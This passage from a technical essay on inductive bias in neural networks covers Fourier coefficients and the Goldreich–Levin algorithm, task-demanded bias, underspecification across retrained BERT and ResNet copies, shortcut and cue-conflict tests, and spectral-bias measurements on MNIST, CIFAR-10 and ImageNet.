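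Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both accounts are probably right. This seems correct, since they measure the hull in different coordinates. Freeborn also describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a network on a few even numbers to return its input unchanged. It worked for nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 is between 6 and 8. But if the inputs are binary digits, every even number ends in 0, so 7, which ends in 1, is outside the hull of any set of even numbers.

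Both sides agree that hull membership is a poor guide to a network's errors. When Bonnasse-Gahot used 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images lay outside the hull, so the two groups could be compared. Distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes more reliably than hull membership. The best measure of distance may depend on the learner. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares inputs by their gradient features, which record how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well and the other three poorly. Its accuracy was higher where the gradient features were more like those of the training data.

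### Measuring one coefficient

Despite these obstacles, a researcher can still measure a single chosen coefficient. A coefficient is the average of f(x)b(x), and a random sample can estimate any average. If the product always lies between −1 and 1, the average over n random inputs is typically off by at most 1/√n. Reducing the error to e therefore takes about 1/e² inputs, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. The number of pixels makes no difference, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. But the sample must be much larger if the product can be enormous on rare inputs, as it can when b(x) is a high power of a pixel value.

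The same sample can also be used to estimate many coefficients. Suppose a function gives each black-and-white image of 784 pixels an output of +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11 million random images with their outputs are enough to estimate all 2⁷⁸⁴ parity coefficients to within 0.01, with 95% probability. But this would require computing about 10²³⁶ averages, which nobody could do.

The hard part is knowing which of the 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients to examine. The squared coefficients of such a function add up to 1, so at most 100 can have a size of 0.1 or more.

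### The Goldreich–Levin algorithm

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published an algorithm in 1989 that does this for functions with outputs of +1 or −1, when all combinations of input values are equally likely. O'Donnell's textbook presents it as a search through groups of parities. The algorithm starts with all the parities in one group and splits them according to whether they include the first input. It then estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each half and discards any half whose sum is too small for it to contain a large coefficient. It repeats these steps on the surviving groups for each later input, until each remaining group contains one parity.

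The search stays manageable because the squared coefficients add up to 1. For a threshold of 0.1, with some allowance for estimation error, the squared coefficients in each surviving group add up to at least 0.0025, so there are never more than 400 surviving groups at once. With 784 inputs, the algorithm makes at most about 627,000 estimates.

The algorithm can estimate the sum of a group's squared coefficients without knowing any of the coefficients. For the AND function of two inputs, one group contains the parities that include x₁, which are x₁ and x₁x₂. When x₂ is +1, AND is always +1, so the average of AND times x₁ is 0. When x₂ is −1, AND equals x₁, so the average is 1. The mean of the two squared averages is ½, which equals the sum of the squared coefficients on x₁ and x₁x₂, ¼ + ¼. In larger problems, the algorithm estimates these squared averages by sampling. It fixes the later inputs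 at random, draws two independent settings of the earlier ones, evaluates the function on both, and multiplies the results.

The algorithm needs a free choice of inputs because after 84 splits it has to compare two images that agree on all of the remaining 700 pixels, and two random images do so with a probability of 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰. We can therefore run it on a trained network, which will classify any image, but not with only a fixed collection of labelled images.

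Even then, the result may be of little use. The coefficients describe the network's behaviour averaged over all black-and-white images, nearly all of which are noise. A simple function may also have no large coefficients. For example, a function that outputs whether most of 783 pixels are white has no coefficient larger than 0.03, so with a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm would return an empty list.

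### How much bias a task demands

If training data leave so many functions open, the learner's bias has to settle the rest. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measure how much it must settle as

bias demanded = −log₂(share of the functions fitting the training data that also generalise)

If one in 1,024 of the functions that fit also generalises, the task demands 10 bits.

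The share depends on which functions one counts. Boopathy and colleagues count all functions made of waves below a frequency limit, which they set for each task according to how close inputs of different classes come to each other. They model the data as lying on spheres of m dimensions, where m is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate an input among the realistic ones. The number of waves then grows like the frequency limit to the power m. Each training example determines only as many wave coefficients as there are classes, and the inductive bias must determine the rest. The number left to the bias therefore grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension but only polynomially with the frequency limit.

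This gives about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and about 10¹⁴⁵ for Omniglot, where the task is to recognise handwritten characters after one example of each. Omniglot's figure is larger, even though its images are simpler, because each input to the learner is a set of 20 images, which leaves more dimensions to generalise over.

These figures are rough upper bounds and depend heavily on the set of functions. In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024), Boopathy, Yue and colleagues later estimated the quantity directly for two other sets. They sampled functions fitted to the training data, then fitted a curve to the distribution of their test errors. Few or none of the samples may reach the desired error, so they used the tail of the curve to estimate the probability of reaching it.

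| Task | 2023 upper bound, bits | 2024 estimate among kernel functions, bits | 2024 estimate among trained networks, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The values in the last column are low because it counts only functions that network training produces, so most of the necessary bias is already present in the set. The number of bits of bias a task demands therefore depends on the set of functions being counted, and a claim about that number means little unless it specifies the set. The order of the three tasks is the same in every column, which makes the ranking more credible than the sizes.

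Low intrinsic dimension solves the counting problem. If eight coordinates were enough to describe every realistic image, a grid with ten values of each would have 100 million points, and a computer could evaluate them all. But someone would first have to find the coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot obtained them from networks that had already learned the task, and the coordinates may not correspond to anything a person could name.

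Low-dimensional data does not make every target easy to learn either. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2021), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues analyse inputs with d dimensions and a target that depends on only d₀ of them. The inputs' variance along those d₀ directions is r² times their variance along the others. For a kernel learner, the effective dimension is the larger of d₀ and d/r². The number of examples needed to learn the degree-k part of the target is roughly the effective dimension raised to the power k. With d = 1,000, d₀ = 10 and equal variances, the quadratic part takes about a million examples. If r² is 100, it takes about a hundred. This reduction depends on the data varying most along the directions the target depends on.

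One experiment added noise to the fine detail in small images of clothing, in both the training and test sets, which spread the variance more evenly across directions. The kernel methods' accuracy fell rapidly. A two-layer network also lost accuracy but did significantly better, as one would expect if it can learn which directions matter.

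## What agreement with ground-truth labels shows

Nobody can graph a function of 784 pixels, but MNIST's images are already labelled by digit, so a researcher can count how often the function agrees with those labels. Dorrell and colleagues did this for the 0s and 1s. Their meta-learner, a convolutional network, received the images without the digit labels and gave each one its own label between 0 and 1. As before, they searched for labels that the learner, here a simple convolutional network, generalises easily, and they required high variance to rule out constant labels. The search consistently found a labelling that separated the two digits and matched the digit for 99% of the images.

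To conclude that the convolutional learner is biased towards digit identity, we have to assume that it generalises this labelling easily and that the labelling is digit identity. The first assumption is fairly safe, because the search minimised the learner's generalisation error. The second is less safe, because the percentage of agreement with the ground-truth labels doesn't determine the whole function. Even if both are true, the result may reflect MNIST more than the learner.

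### Digit, ink or cluster

Luck can't explain the match. A random labelling of 10,000 images would almost always agree with the digits on between 48% and 52% of them.

The variance requirement did help, though, because it led the search towards a roughly even split, which the digits provide. Numbers between 0 and 1 have the highest possible variance, 0.25, when half are 0 and half are 1. MNIST contains similar numbers of images of the digits 0 and 1, so separating them comes close to this maximum. A labelling that singled out the most slanted tenth of the images would have a variance of only 0.09.

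Handwritten 0s and 1s also differ in features other than their identity. A 0 usually takes more ink than a 1, covers a wider area and has an empty middle. Suppose a threshold on total ink sorted 95% of the images correctly. A labelling that matches the digits on 99% of images would then match the ink rule on 94% to 96%, so it couldn't be exactly that rule. But a rule that combined ink with the brightness of the middle pixels might also match the digits on 99% of images. Two rules that are each within 1% of the digits differ from each other on at most 2% of images, and the 99% figure alone doesn't show which one the labelling follows. One test would be to draw 1s with a thick pen and 0s with a thin one, then check how the trained meta-learner labels them. Dorrell and colleagues report no such test.

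They also report no comparison with a clustering algorithm, which might have found the same split without any learner. The standard algorithm, k-means, assigns each image to the group whose average image is nearest, pixel by pixel. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) used it to sort 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8 into four groups. One group was 94.0% 1s, another was 83.6% 0s, and the other two were 72.4% 3s and 62.4% 8s. K-means would probably do better with only 0s and 1s to separate. If so, the MNIST result doesn't distinguish a bias of convolutional networks from a gap in the data that almost any method would find. Repeating the search with a linear learner would help settle this.

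For linear learners, searching for an easy labelling is nearly the same as searching for clusters. In *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) analyse a search whose learner is a linear classifier that receives features from large pretrained networks instead of raw pixels. Gradient descent drives this classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest image on either side. They show that the search's loss can be low only if this margin is wide. The search therefore favours labellings whose boundary runs through a wide gap in the data, a criterion other researchers had already used for clustering. The proof covers two classes and assumes, for simplicity, that the classifier is tested on its own training images.

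Gadetsky and colleagues built a method called TURTLE on this result. Its labels matched the human ones better than k-means clusters did on all five datasets where they ran k-means on the same features. For each of 26 image datasets, they also produced 50 labellings with different settings and scored each labelling by how well a linear classifier trained on it generalised. The correlation between this score and the match to human labels averaged 0.61. *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (Gadetsky, 2023) had reported a similar correlation for an earlier version of the method, and *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026) takes up the same idea.

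In these experiments, easy labellings tend to resemble human ones. But the features came from networks such as CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images with text from the web. That text describes images in human categories, so the resemblance may come more from the features than from the linear learner's inductive bias.

Without pretrained features, the match is much weaker. Atanov and colleagues searched for easy labellings of CIFAR-10, using raw pixels, and compared them with human labellings made by dividing the ten classes into two groups of five. The network generalised about as well on the discovered labellings as on the human ones, but the search found no close match for most of the human labellings. The near-perfect match on MNIST therefore probably depends heavily on the choice of two digits that look very different.

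### What the percentage measures

For two functions f and g with outputs of +1 or −1,

agreement = total probability of the inputs x where f(x) = g(x) = (1 + ⟨f, g⟩)/2

An agreement of 99% corresponds to an inner product of 0.98. The squared difference is 4 wherever the functions disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.04.

Agreement weights each input by its probability, so inputs that never occur don't count. High agreement therefore only weakly limits the disagreement after the input distribution changes. If no input becomes more than r times as common, the disagreement can grow by at most a factor of r. With r = 50, a disagreement of 1% could become 50%. If the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred before, no such limit applies.

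Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, give an extreme example. The target is the parity of d inputs, where d is even. The inputs are perfectly correlated in the data, so they are either all +1 or all −1. The product of an even number of −1s is 1, so the parity is 1 on every example in the data. A function that always returns 1 therefore agrees with every label.

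Lavie and Ringel also consider a mixture, in which a small share α of the data comes from the uniform distribution, where every combination of values is equally likely. The constant function is wrong on half of that share, so its error is α/2. With α = 0.02, it matches parity as well as the meta-learner's labels matched the MNIST digits:

| Input distribution | Agreement between parity and the constant 1 |
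|---|---|
| All inputs equal | 100% |
| 98% all equal, 2% uniform | 99% |
| Uniform | 50% |

Parity and a constant function are orthogonal under the uniform distribution, where parity of many inputs is very hard to learn and a constant is trivial. Someone who saw only the 99% agreement could conclude that the learner had a strong bias towards parity.

Lavie and Ringel address this by training on the real data but comparing functions on a second distribution, chosen for its symmetry. They suggest distributions that are as spread out as possible, because on these, complicated functions remain distinct from simple ones. They also bound how well a kernel learner can do by this standard. Comparing functions this way distinguishes the constant function from the target, but it requires a target defined on the second distribution. Parity is defined for every combination of inputs, but digit identity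 is not, since an image of random pixels is neither a 0 nor a 1. Lavie and Ringel acknowledge that for more complicated domains it is an open question which dataset truly reflects a given feature. They also warn against assuming that a learner that fails to learn parity in this sense will do badly on the original data, where the constant function does very well.

### Equal scores, different functions

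The same thing happens with ordinary language data, not only in artificial cases like parity on correlated inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

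The small differences between such scores may be mostly noise from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained a version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. Across runs, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the full distribution the test set came from.

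McCoy and colleagues then used a diagnostic set called HANS, which contains sentences where common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the 100 copies, where guessing would give 50%. A score of 0% suggests a systematic error, since a network that was guessing would sometimes be right. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted the copies into those that used syntax and those that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. The two groups lay in separate regions of weight space.

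In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions with equally good test scores. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

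D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread in 100 copies of BERT that rated how alike two sentences were. The correlation between each copy's ratings and human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90. They then compared how similar each copy rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

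This spread is evidence about inductive bias. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if the training data favor a shortcut, identically trained copies should all have the same defect. If the copies differ, the random seed must have determined which function each one learned, because the data and the rest of the procedure did not. A wide spread therefore suggests that the learner has only a weak bias between these functions. When all the copies fail in the same way, it is harder to know whether the cause is the learner or the data.

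These models are old and small by current standards, so the percentages don't carry over to today's systems. D'Amour and colleagues did compare two scales. They used photographs from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a collection that shows some of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs of these objects and 50.9% of the ObjectNet ones. For a larger network pretrained on far more images, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Scale reduced the disagreement in both cases, but by a smaller factor on the unusual photographs. The basic problem was still present in 2025, both in the orbit-predicting network that Vafa and colleagues studied and in the small models of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

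A shifted test set such as HANS or ObjectNet can reveal differences between models that an ordinary test set misses, but the correct answer must still be clear after the shift. A low score is also ambiguous on its own, because the shifted inputs may be harder to recognise, as pixelated photographs are. HANS is more informative because its designers first identified specific shortcuts, then chose sentences on which each shortcut gives a definite wrong answer.

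### Inputs whose cues conflict

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels or location, and its accuracy on new pictures made in the same way could not show which rule it had learned.

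When Geirhos and colleagues removed the link between location and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by location. They note that a convolutional network's architecture would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. The labels were the same for both networks, so a perfect score on pictures that kept the link would not have revealed this difference in inductive bias.

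In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture usually both indicate the right class, so accuracy can't show which one a network relies on. A cue-conflict test uses a picture in which the two cues indicate different classes, so the network's answer shows which cue it followed. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image classifiers of the time labelled as an elephant.

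Atanov and colleagues create conflicts without editing pictures, by training on images where two labellings match and testing on images where they differ. When they set human labels for CIFAR-10 against an easy labelling found by their search, accuracy on the human labels fell from 78%, measured with a random split into training and test images, to 41%. On photographs of faces labelled by whether the hair was blond, it fell from 94% to 42%. The second labelling for the faces came from a network with random weights, so the competing cue need not be one that a person would think of.

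People can only design a conflict between cues they know about. Geirhos and colleagues point to high-frequency patterns in photographs that are almost invisible to people but help to predict the class. Researchers often call these predictive but non-robust features, because changes too small to notice can alter them. A network that relies on such a pattern could pass every test that sets shape against texture. A cue-conflict test also assumes that the network treats an image with conflicting cues much as it treats ordinary ones. Few training photographs show a cat with elephant skin, and a network that classifies that image by its texture might use both shape and texture on a normal cat.

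### Agreement between trained networks

Atanov and colleagues' agreement score compares the predictions of two trained networks with each other instead of with the labels. If the networks agree more often than their accuracy implies, they must share some mistakes, which suggests that the learner has a consistent bias of its own.

The BERT copies agreed in this way on ordinary sentences. They gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples, whereas two networks that are each right 84% of the time would agree on about 72% if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the two wrong answers.

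On ObjectNet, a copy of ResNet-50 classified 25.9% of the photographs correctly on average, but two copies gave the same answer on 49.1%. Both can be right on at most about 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 classes to choose from, so this much agreement can't be coincidence. The copies disagree a lot, as D'Amour and colleagues emphasise, but they also share a strong tendency towards particular errors. Comparing their answers with ground-truth labels would show only that those answers were wrong.

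This approach needs no labels, so researchers can use it on inputs that have no correct answer. Atanov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their outputs on flowers, house numbers, satellite images and noise. For two of the three architectures, agreement on the discovered labellings hardly changed across these datasets. Agreement on the human labellings varied much more, perhaps because most of these images contain nothing that matches categories such as animals and vehicles. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses the same kind of score on unlabelled data from outside the training distribution to estimate how well a function fits a learner's bias.

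However, we can't tell from agreement which function the networks share. Networks can also appear to share a mistake when the label is wrong. All 100 BERT copies disagreed with the label on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples, and McCoy and colleagues think some of these labels are incorrect. Like accuracy, agreement also depends on the inputs. If researchers had measured it only on ordinary sentences, they would have had no reason to suspect that the copies would differ on swapped ones.

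### Match, mismatch and partial match

The 99% match on MNIST supports only the claim that the learner easily generalises some function that differs from digit identity on about one in a hundred images of this kind. Claiming that the learner favours digit identity in particular would require evidence that the match holds when ink, width and position no longer correlate with the digit. Attributing the result to the convolutional architecture would require evidence that k-means and other learners don't find the same split.

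Suppose instead that the labelling had matched the digits on only half of the images. Its coefficient on the digit label would then be about zero, so the function couldn't be digit identity or anything close to it. The function could still be simple, like the green-pixel rule. Digit identity could also still be easy to learn, since even small convolutional networks separate 0s from 1s almost perfectly. The search returns one easy function at a time, and it might have returned digit identity next.

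A partial match is the hardest to interpret. If a function agrees with the digit label on 80% of the images, their inner product is 0.6, so the projection onto the label accounts for 36% of the function's squared size. The function might follow the digits and make mistakes on a random fifth of the images, or it might follow a different rule, such as total ink, that agrees with the digits on four images in five. Looking at the mismatched images can help to decide. They will be heavy 1s and light 0s if the rule is total ink, and will have nothing in common if the mistakes are random. But this check works only if someone considers total ink as a possible rule. Describing the remaining 64% of the function requires reference functions other than the digit label.

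## Projection onto Fourier modes

Fourier modes, which are sine and cosine waves, can describe the part of a function that a comparison with digit labels misses. Weighted sums of these waves can approximate any reasonable function of pixel values, so they form a basis that requires no labels and no guesses about features such as ink or slant. The waves can also be ordered by how quickly their output changes, which many researchers connect with simplicity. A function of images has far too many Fourier coefficients to compute them all, so researchers have replaced the full Fourier transform with partial measurements, each of which omits different information.

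### Two meanings of frequency

A Fourier mode over images is a function such as sin(2πk·x), where x lists the pixel values, k lists one number for each pixel, and k·x is the sum of their products. The output stays constant when x moves at right angles to k, and completes one cycle when x moves a distance of 1/|k| along k. The length |k| is the mode's **function frequency**. If a function has large coefficients on modes of high function frequency, its output can change a great deal when the whole image changes slightly.

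**Image frequency** is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next in a single picture. It is low for a clear sky and high for a fine mesh. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) warn against confusing image frequency with function frequency, which they call "response frequency".

A function can depend only on low image frequencies and still oscillate rapidly as its input changes, or depend on high ones without oscillating at all. The function sin(1000m), where m is the image's average brightness, depends only on the lowest image frequency, but its output oscillates as the image gets slightly brighter. A function that multiplies the pixels by a fine chequerboard of +1s and −1s and adds up the results depends only on the finest detail an image can contain, but it is linear, so its output never oscillates.

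### Spectral bias

**Spectral bias** is the tendency to learn slowly varying components of a target before rapidly varying ones. The name comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* by Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018). They trained a six-layer network on a function of one variable, the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. Because the network had only one input, they could compute its Fourier transform throughout training. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. When they randomly perturbed the trained weights, the high frequencies deteriorated much more than the low ones.

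Part of their explanation is a limit on how fast training can change each frequency. Along a given direction, the Fourier coefficients of a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) shrink at least as fast as 1/k^(Δ+1), where k is the frequency and Δ is between 1 and the number of inputs. As a result, the limit on how fast gradient descent can change them shrinks roughly like 1/k^Δ. Even when Δ = 1, which gives the slowest decay, the limit at frequency 50 is a tenth of the limit at frequency 5.

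Xu and colleagues independently observed the same order. They also showed that an iterative method can follow the opposite order. On a standard differential equation, a neural network found the low frequencies of the solution first, whereas the Jacobi method, a traditional solver, found the high frequencies first.

The order in which a network learns components can lead to an inductive bias, meaning a preference among functions that fit the training data equally well, because training slows down as the error disappears. If slowly varying components are enough to fit the training data, little error remains to drive the learning of rapidly varying ones. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why networks generalise well on natural images and badly on parity. Flipping any one input flips a parity, so a parity of many inputs is a high-frequency function, and a network that fits its training examples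 with slowly varying components will be wrong on other inputs.

### One direction at a time

To test this on images, Xu and colleagues computed the transform along one direction only. They chose the first **principal component**, the direction in pixel space along which the training images vary most. If p is this direction and yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, their coefficient at frequency k is

ŷ(k) = average over images of yᵢ exp(−2πi k p·xᵢ)

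The i in the exponent is the square root of −1. They computed the same quantity from the network's outputs during training and compared the two. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the relative error fell first at low frequencies, and they report similar results for other directions.

The formula uses only the average output at each position along p, so very different functions can have the same projected transform. Let an input consist of two independent numbers, a spread evenly between −3 and 3 and b spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first principal component is then the a axis. Consider the functions

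f = a + b and g = a + sin(100πb)

At any given a, both b and sin(100πb) average to zero, so f and g have the same projected transform as the function a. But f is linear, while g goes through 100 full cycles as b crosses its range. Checking the b axis as well would separate these two, but checking each axis in turn is not enough in general. For example, the product ab averages to zero at each value of a and at each value of b, so its projections onto both axes are zero.

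The projected transform also depends on where the images lie. If the label were 1 for every image, the formula would give the Fourier transform of the images' positions along p, which is concentrated at low frequencies when the positions are smoothly spread. Labels assigned at random would produce much the same low-frequency peak, with a little noise. Xu and colleagues point out that low frequencies dominate the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a low-frequency peak along a single direction is weak evidence that digit identity varies slowly.

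A further difficulty is that networks learn faster along some directions than others, whatever the frequency. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, prove this for wide networks with several layers but no nonlinear units. Early in training, the weights for principal component j after t steps are approximately

λʲᵗ × (initial weights) + (1 − λʲᵗ) × (best weights), with λʲ = 1 − μLdⱼ

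where λʲᵗ means λʲ multiplied by itself t times, μ is the learning rate, L is the number of layers and dⱼ measures how much the data vary along the component. If μL is 0.01, a component with d = 50 has lost 99.9% of its initial weights after ten steps, and one with d = 1 has lost about 10%.

A linear network could produce Xu and colleagues' pattern without ever representing a wave. Suppose the inputs are pairs (a, b), with a between −1 and 1 and b = 0.1 sin(20a), and the target is a + 10b. The network learns the weight on a quickly, because a varies a lot, and learns the weight on b later. A plot of the output against a shows a straight line first and a ripple of sin(20a) afterwards, which looks like learning low frequencies before high ones. But the network computes a linear function of its two inputs at every stage.

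Whitening the images, or rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, is one way to separate the effects. In linear networks, this removed the difference in learning speed between components. Hacohen and Weinshall also trained networks separately and measured how consistently the networks learned the same images early. This consistency weakened with whitened images but did not disappear, and it was also present in linear networks, which are too simple to show much spectral bias. Hacohen and Weinshall conclude that the two biases are distinct. Repeating the projected transform on whitened images would be a useful test of spectral bias.

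Xu and colleagues call the projection insufficient because nobody can check every informative direction, so they add a second method that blurs the labels. The low-frequency part of the label at image xᵢ is a weighted average of all the labels, with weights that decrease with distance as exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2δ). The high-frequency part is the remainder, and δ sets the boundary between them. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compare each part with the corresponding part of the labels. For a range of values of δ, the low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error, both in small networks and in VGG16, a larger convolutional network. This is better evidence than the projection because distance depends on every direction, but it gives only two numbers for each δ and doesn't show which waves make up either part.

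### Waves added to the labels

Researchers can add a known wave to the target and check whether the network learns it, rather than look for waves in a learned function. Rahaman and colleagues did this with two MNIST digits. They labelled one digit 0 and the other 1, then added β sin(k|x|) to the labels, where |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They trained a network on these altered labels and tested it against the original ones.

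A low-frequency wave worsened the network's best test score, and a larger amplitude β worsened it further. With a high-frequency wave, the amplitude hardly mattered. The test error first fell as the network learned the digits, then rose as it began to fit the wave. In a related experiment, Rahaman and colleagues built the noise from the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, which resemble waves of increasing frequency. The test error was lowest after about 200 steps, when the network matched the true labels.

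Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the method to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Their labels are probabilities, and the wave determines how much probability to take from the correct class and spread evenly over all ten:

new label = (1 − S) × original label + S/10, with S = α(1 + sin(2πf(|x| − average |x|)))

The measure is the network's loss on the original labels minus its loss on the labels with the wave, taken at its lowest value during training. A higher minimum means that the network fits the wave more readily. During 250 passes through the data, networks fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately and never fitted the highest-frequency ones. Wider networks fitted a wave of a given frequency more readily than narrow ones, so width weakened the spectral bias.

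This design measures the learner more directly than a transform of a finished function does, because the researchers know exactly which component they added. But it tests very few components. Each frequency has only one radial wave, which depends on a single property of the image, roughly its overall brightness. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also note that they have to retrain every network from scratch, and that because the method changes the labels, it can't isolate the effect of the training data, for example when they add modified copies of images.

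Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also combined the two meanings of frequency by using waves along directions in pixel space that were themselves striped images. They kept the function frequency at 0.038 and varied the fineness of the stripes. Networks responded most to waves along coarse striped patterns, which have low but non-zero image frequencies. This could be because natural images vary most along these patterns, so the training data cover them more densely. Convolutional architecture is another possible explanation, and the researchers leave the cause open.

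### Straight paths between images

Their other method requires no retraining. They take two test images, X₀ and X₁, and blend them as (1 − λ)X₀ + λX₁, usually at 50 to 100 evenly spaced points along the line between them. The trained network gives class probabilities for each blend. These probabilities are a function of λ alone, so their Fourier transform is easy to compute. They summarize the result as the share of the total coefficient size at frequencies above 0.05 cycles per step.

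The CIFAR-10 experiment used 200 random pairs of images from each of the ten classes and 200 from each of the 45 pairs of classes, which gives 2,000 paths within classes and 9,000 between them. The ImageNet experiment used 50 paths within each of the 1,000 classes and 1,000 paths between classes. As a check, the measure was applied to the labels from the previous experiment, whose frequency was known, and it increased with that frequency.

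On CIFAR-10, more accurate networks had less high-frequency content within classes and more between them. The gap widened with longer training, more data, better architectures, better data augmentation, and training a network to imitate another of the same design. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues interpret this as better separation of the classes, with smooth behaviour within each class and sharp boundaries between them. On ImageNet, the gap also grew during training, but within-class frequency fell in some architectures and rose in others, such as CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. The ImageNet ResNet-50 also varied more within classes with more diverse images.

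Part of the link with accuracy comes from the measure itself. A discrete Fourier transform treats a path as though it repeated endlessly, so a path whose first and last outputs differ contains a jump. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 points scores higher than one that stays at 0 and jumps to 1 halfway, with about 39% of its total coefficient size above the threshold compared with about 34%.

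An accurate network nearly always predicts different classes at the two ends of a between-class path and the same class at both ends of a within-class path. If errors are independent, a network with 90% accuracy misclassifies at least one end of about 19% of within-class paths, compared with about 6% for a network with 97% accuracy. The less accurate network would therefore tend to score higher on within-class paths even if its boundaries were equally smooth. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked the measure only on within-class paths with a fixed original label, where this problem doesn't arise. Comparing only paths whose ends the network classifies correctly would remove some of the problem, but between-class paths would still contain a jump.

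Fridovich-Keil and colleagues say the paths reveal only part of the function's spectrum. A high-frequency wave perpendicular to a path is constant along it. Most points on a path also superimpose two images and so don't resemble a real photograph. They suggest using paths that stay closer to realistic images, which a generative network could supply.

### Bands of image detail

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found that a path measure can miss differences between large networks. They varied the smoothness of CLIP models by replacing the standard ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a unit that rounds off the corner by an amount that depends on a parameter β. At β = 1 the unit is an ordinary ReLU, and lower values make it smoother. They then fine-tuned each version on CIFAR-10.

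They adapted the older measure from *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. It adds up all the changes in a class score along a path between two images and divides by the distance between them. They report the inverse, so a higher number means a simpler function. One weakness is that doubling all of a network's scores doubles the total change, even though the function has the same shape.

The new measure splits each image into spatial frequency bands, where the low band covers the lowest 25% of the frequency range and the high band the top 20%. It blends only one band of an image towards the same band of another image, and records how much the class score changes per unit of distance moved. It then divides the low band's rate of change by the high band's, which cancels any overall scaling of the scores.

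| Network and measure | β = 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older path measure | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, band ratio | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101, older path measure | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-101, band ratio | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

For ResNet-50, the band ratio rises steadily as the units become smoother, while the path measure barely changes. Nearly all of the rise comes from a fall in sensitivity to the high band, from 2.06 to 1.33. The ratio is less regular for the larger ResNet-101. It drops at β = 0.8 because sensitivity to the high band jumps from 6.86 to 7.69, and Chang and colleagues suggest that numerical instability may be responsible.

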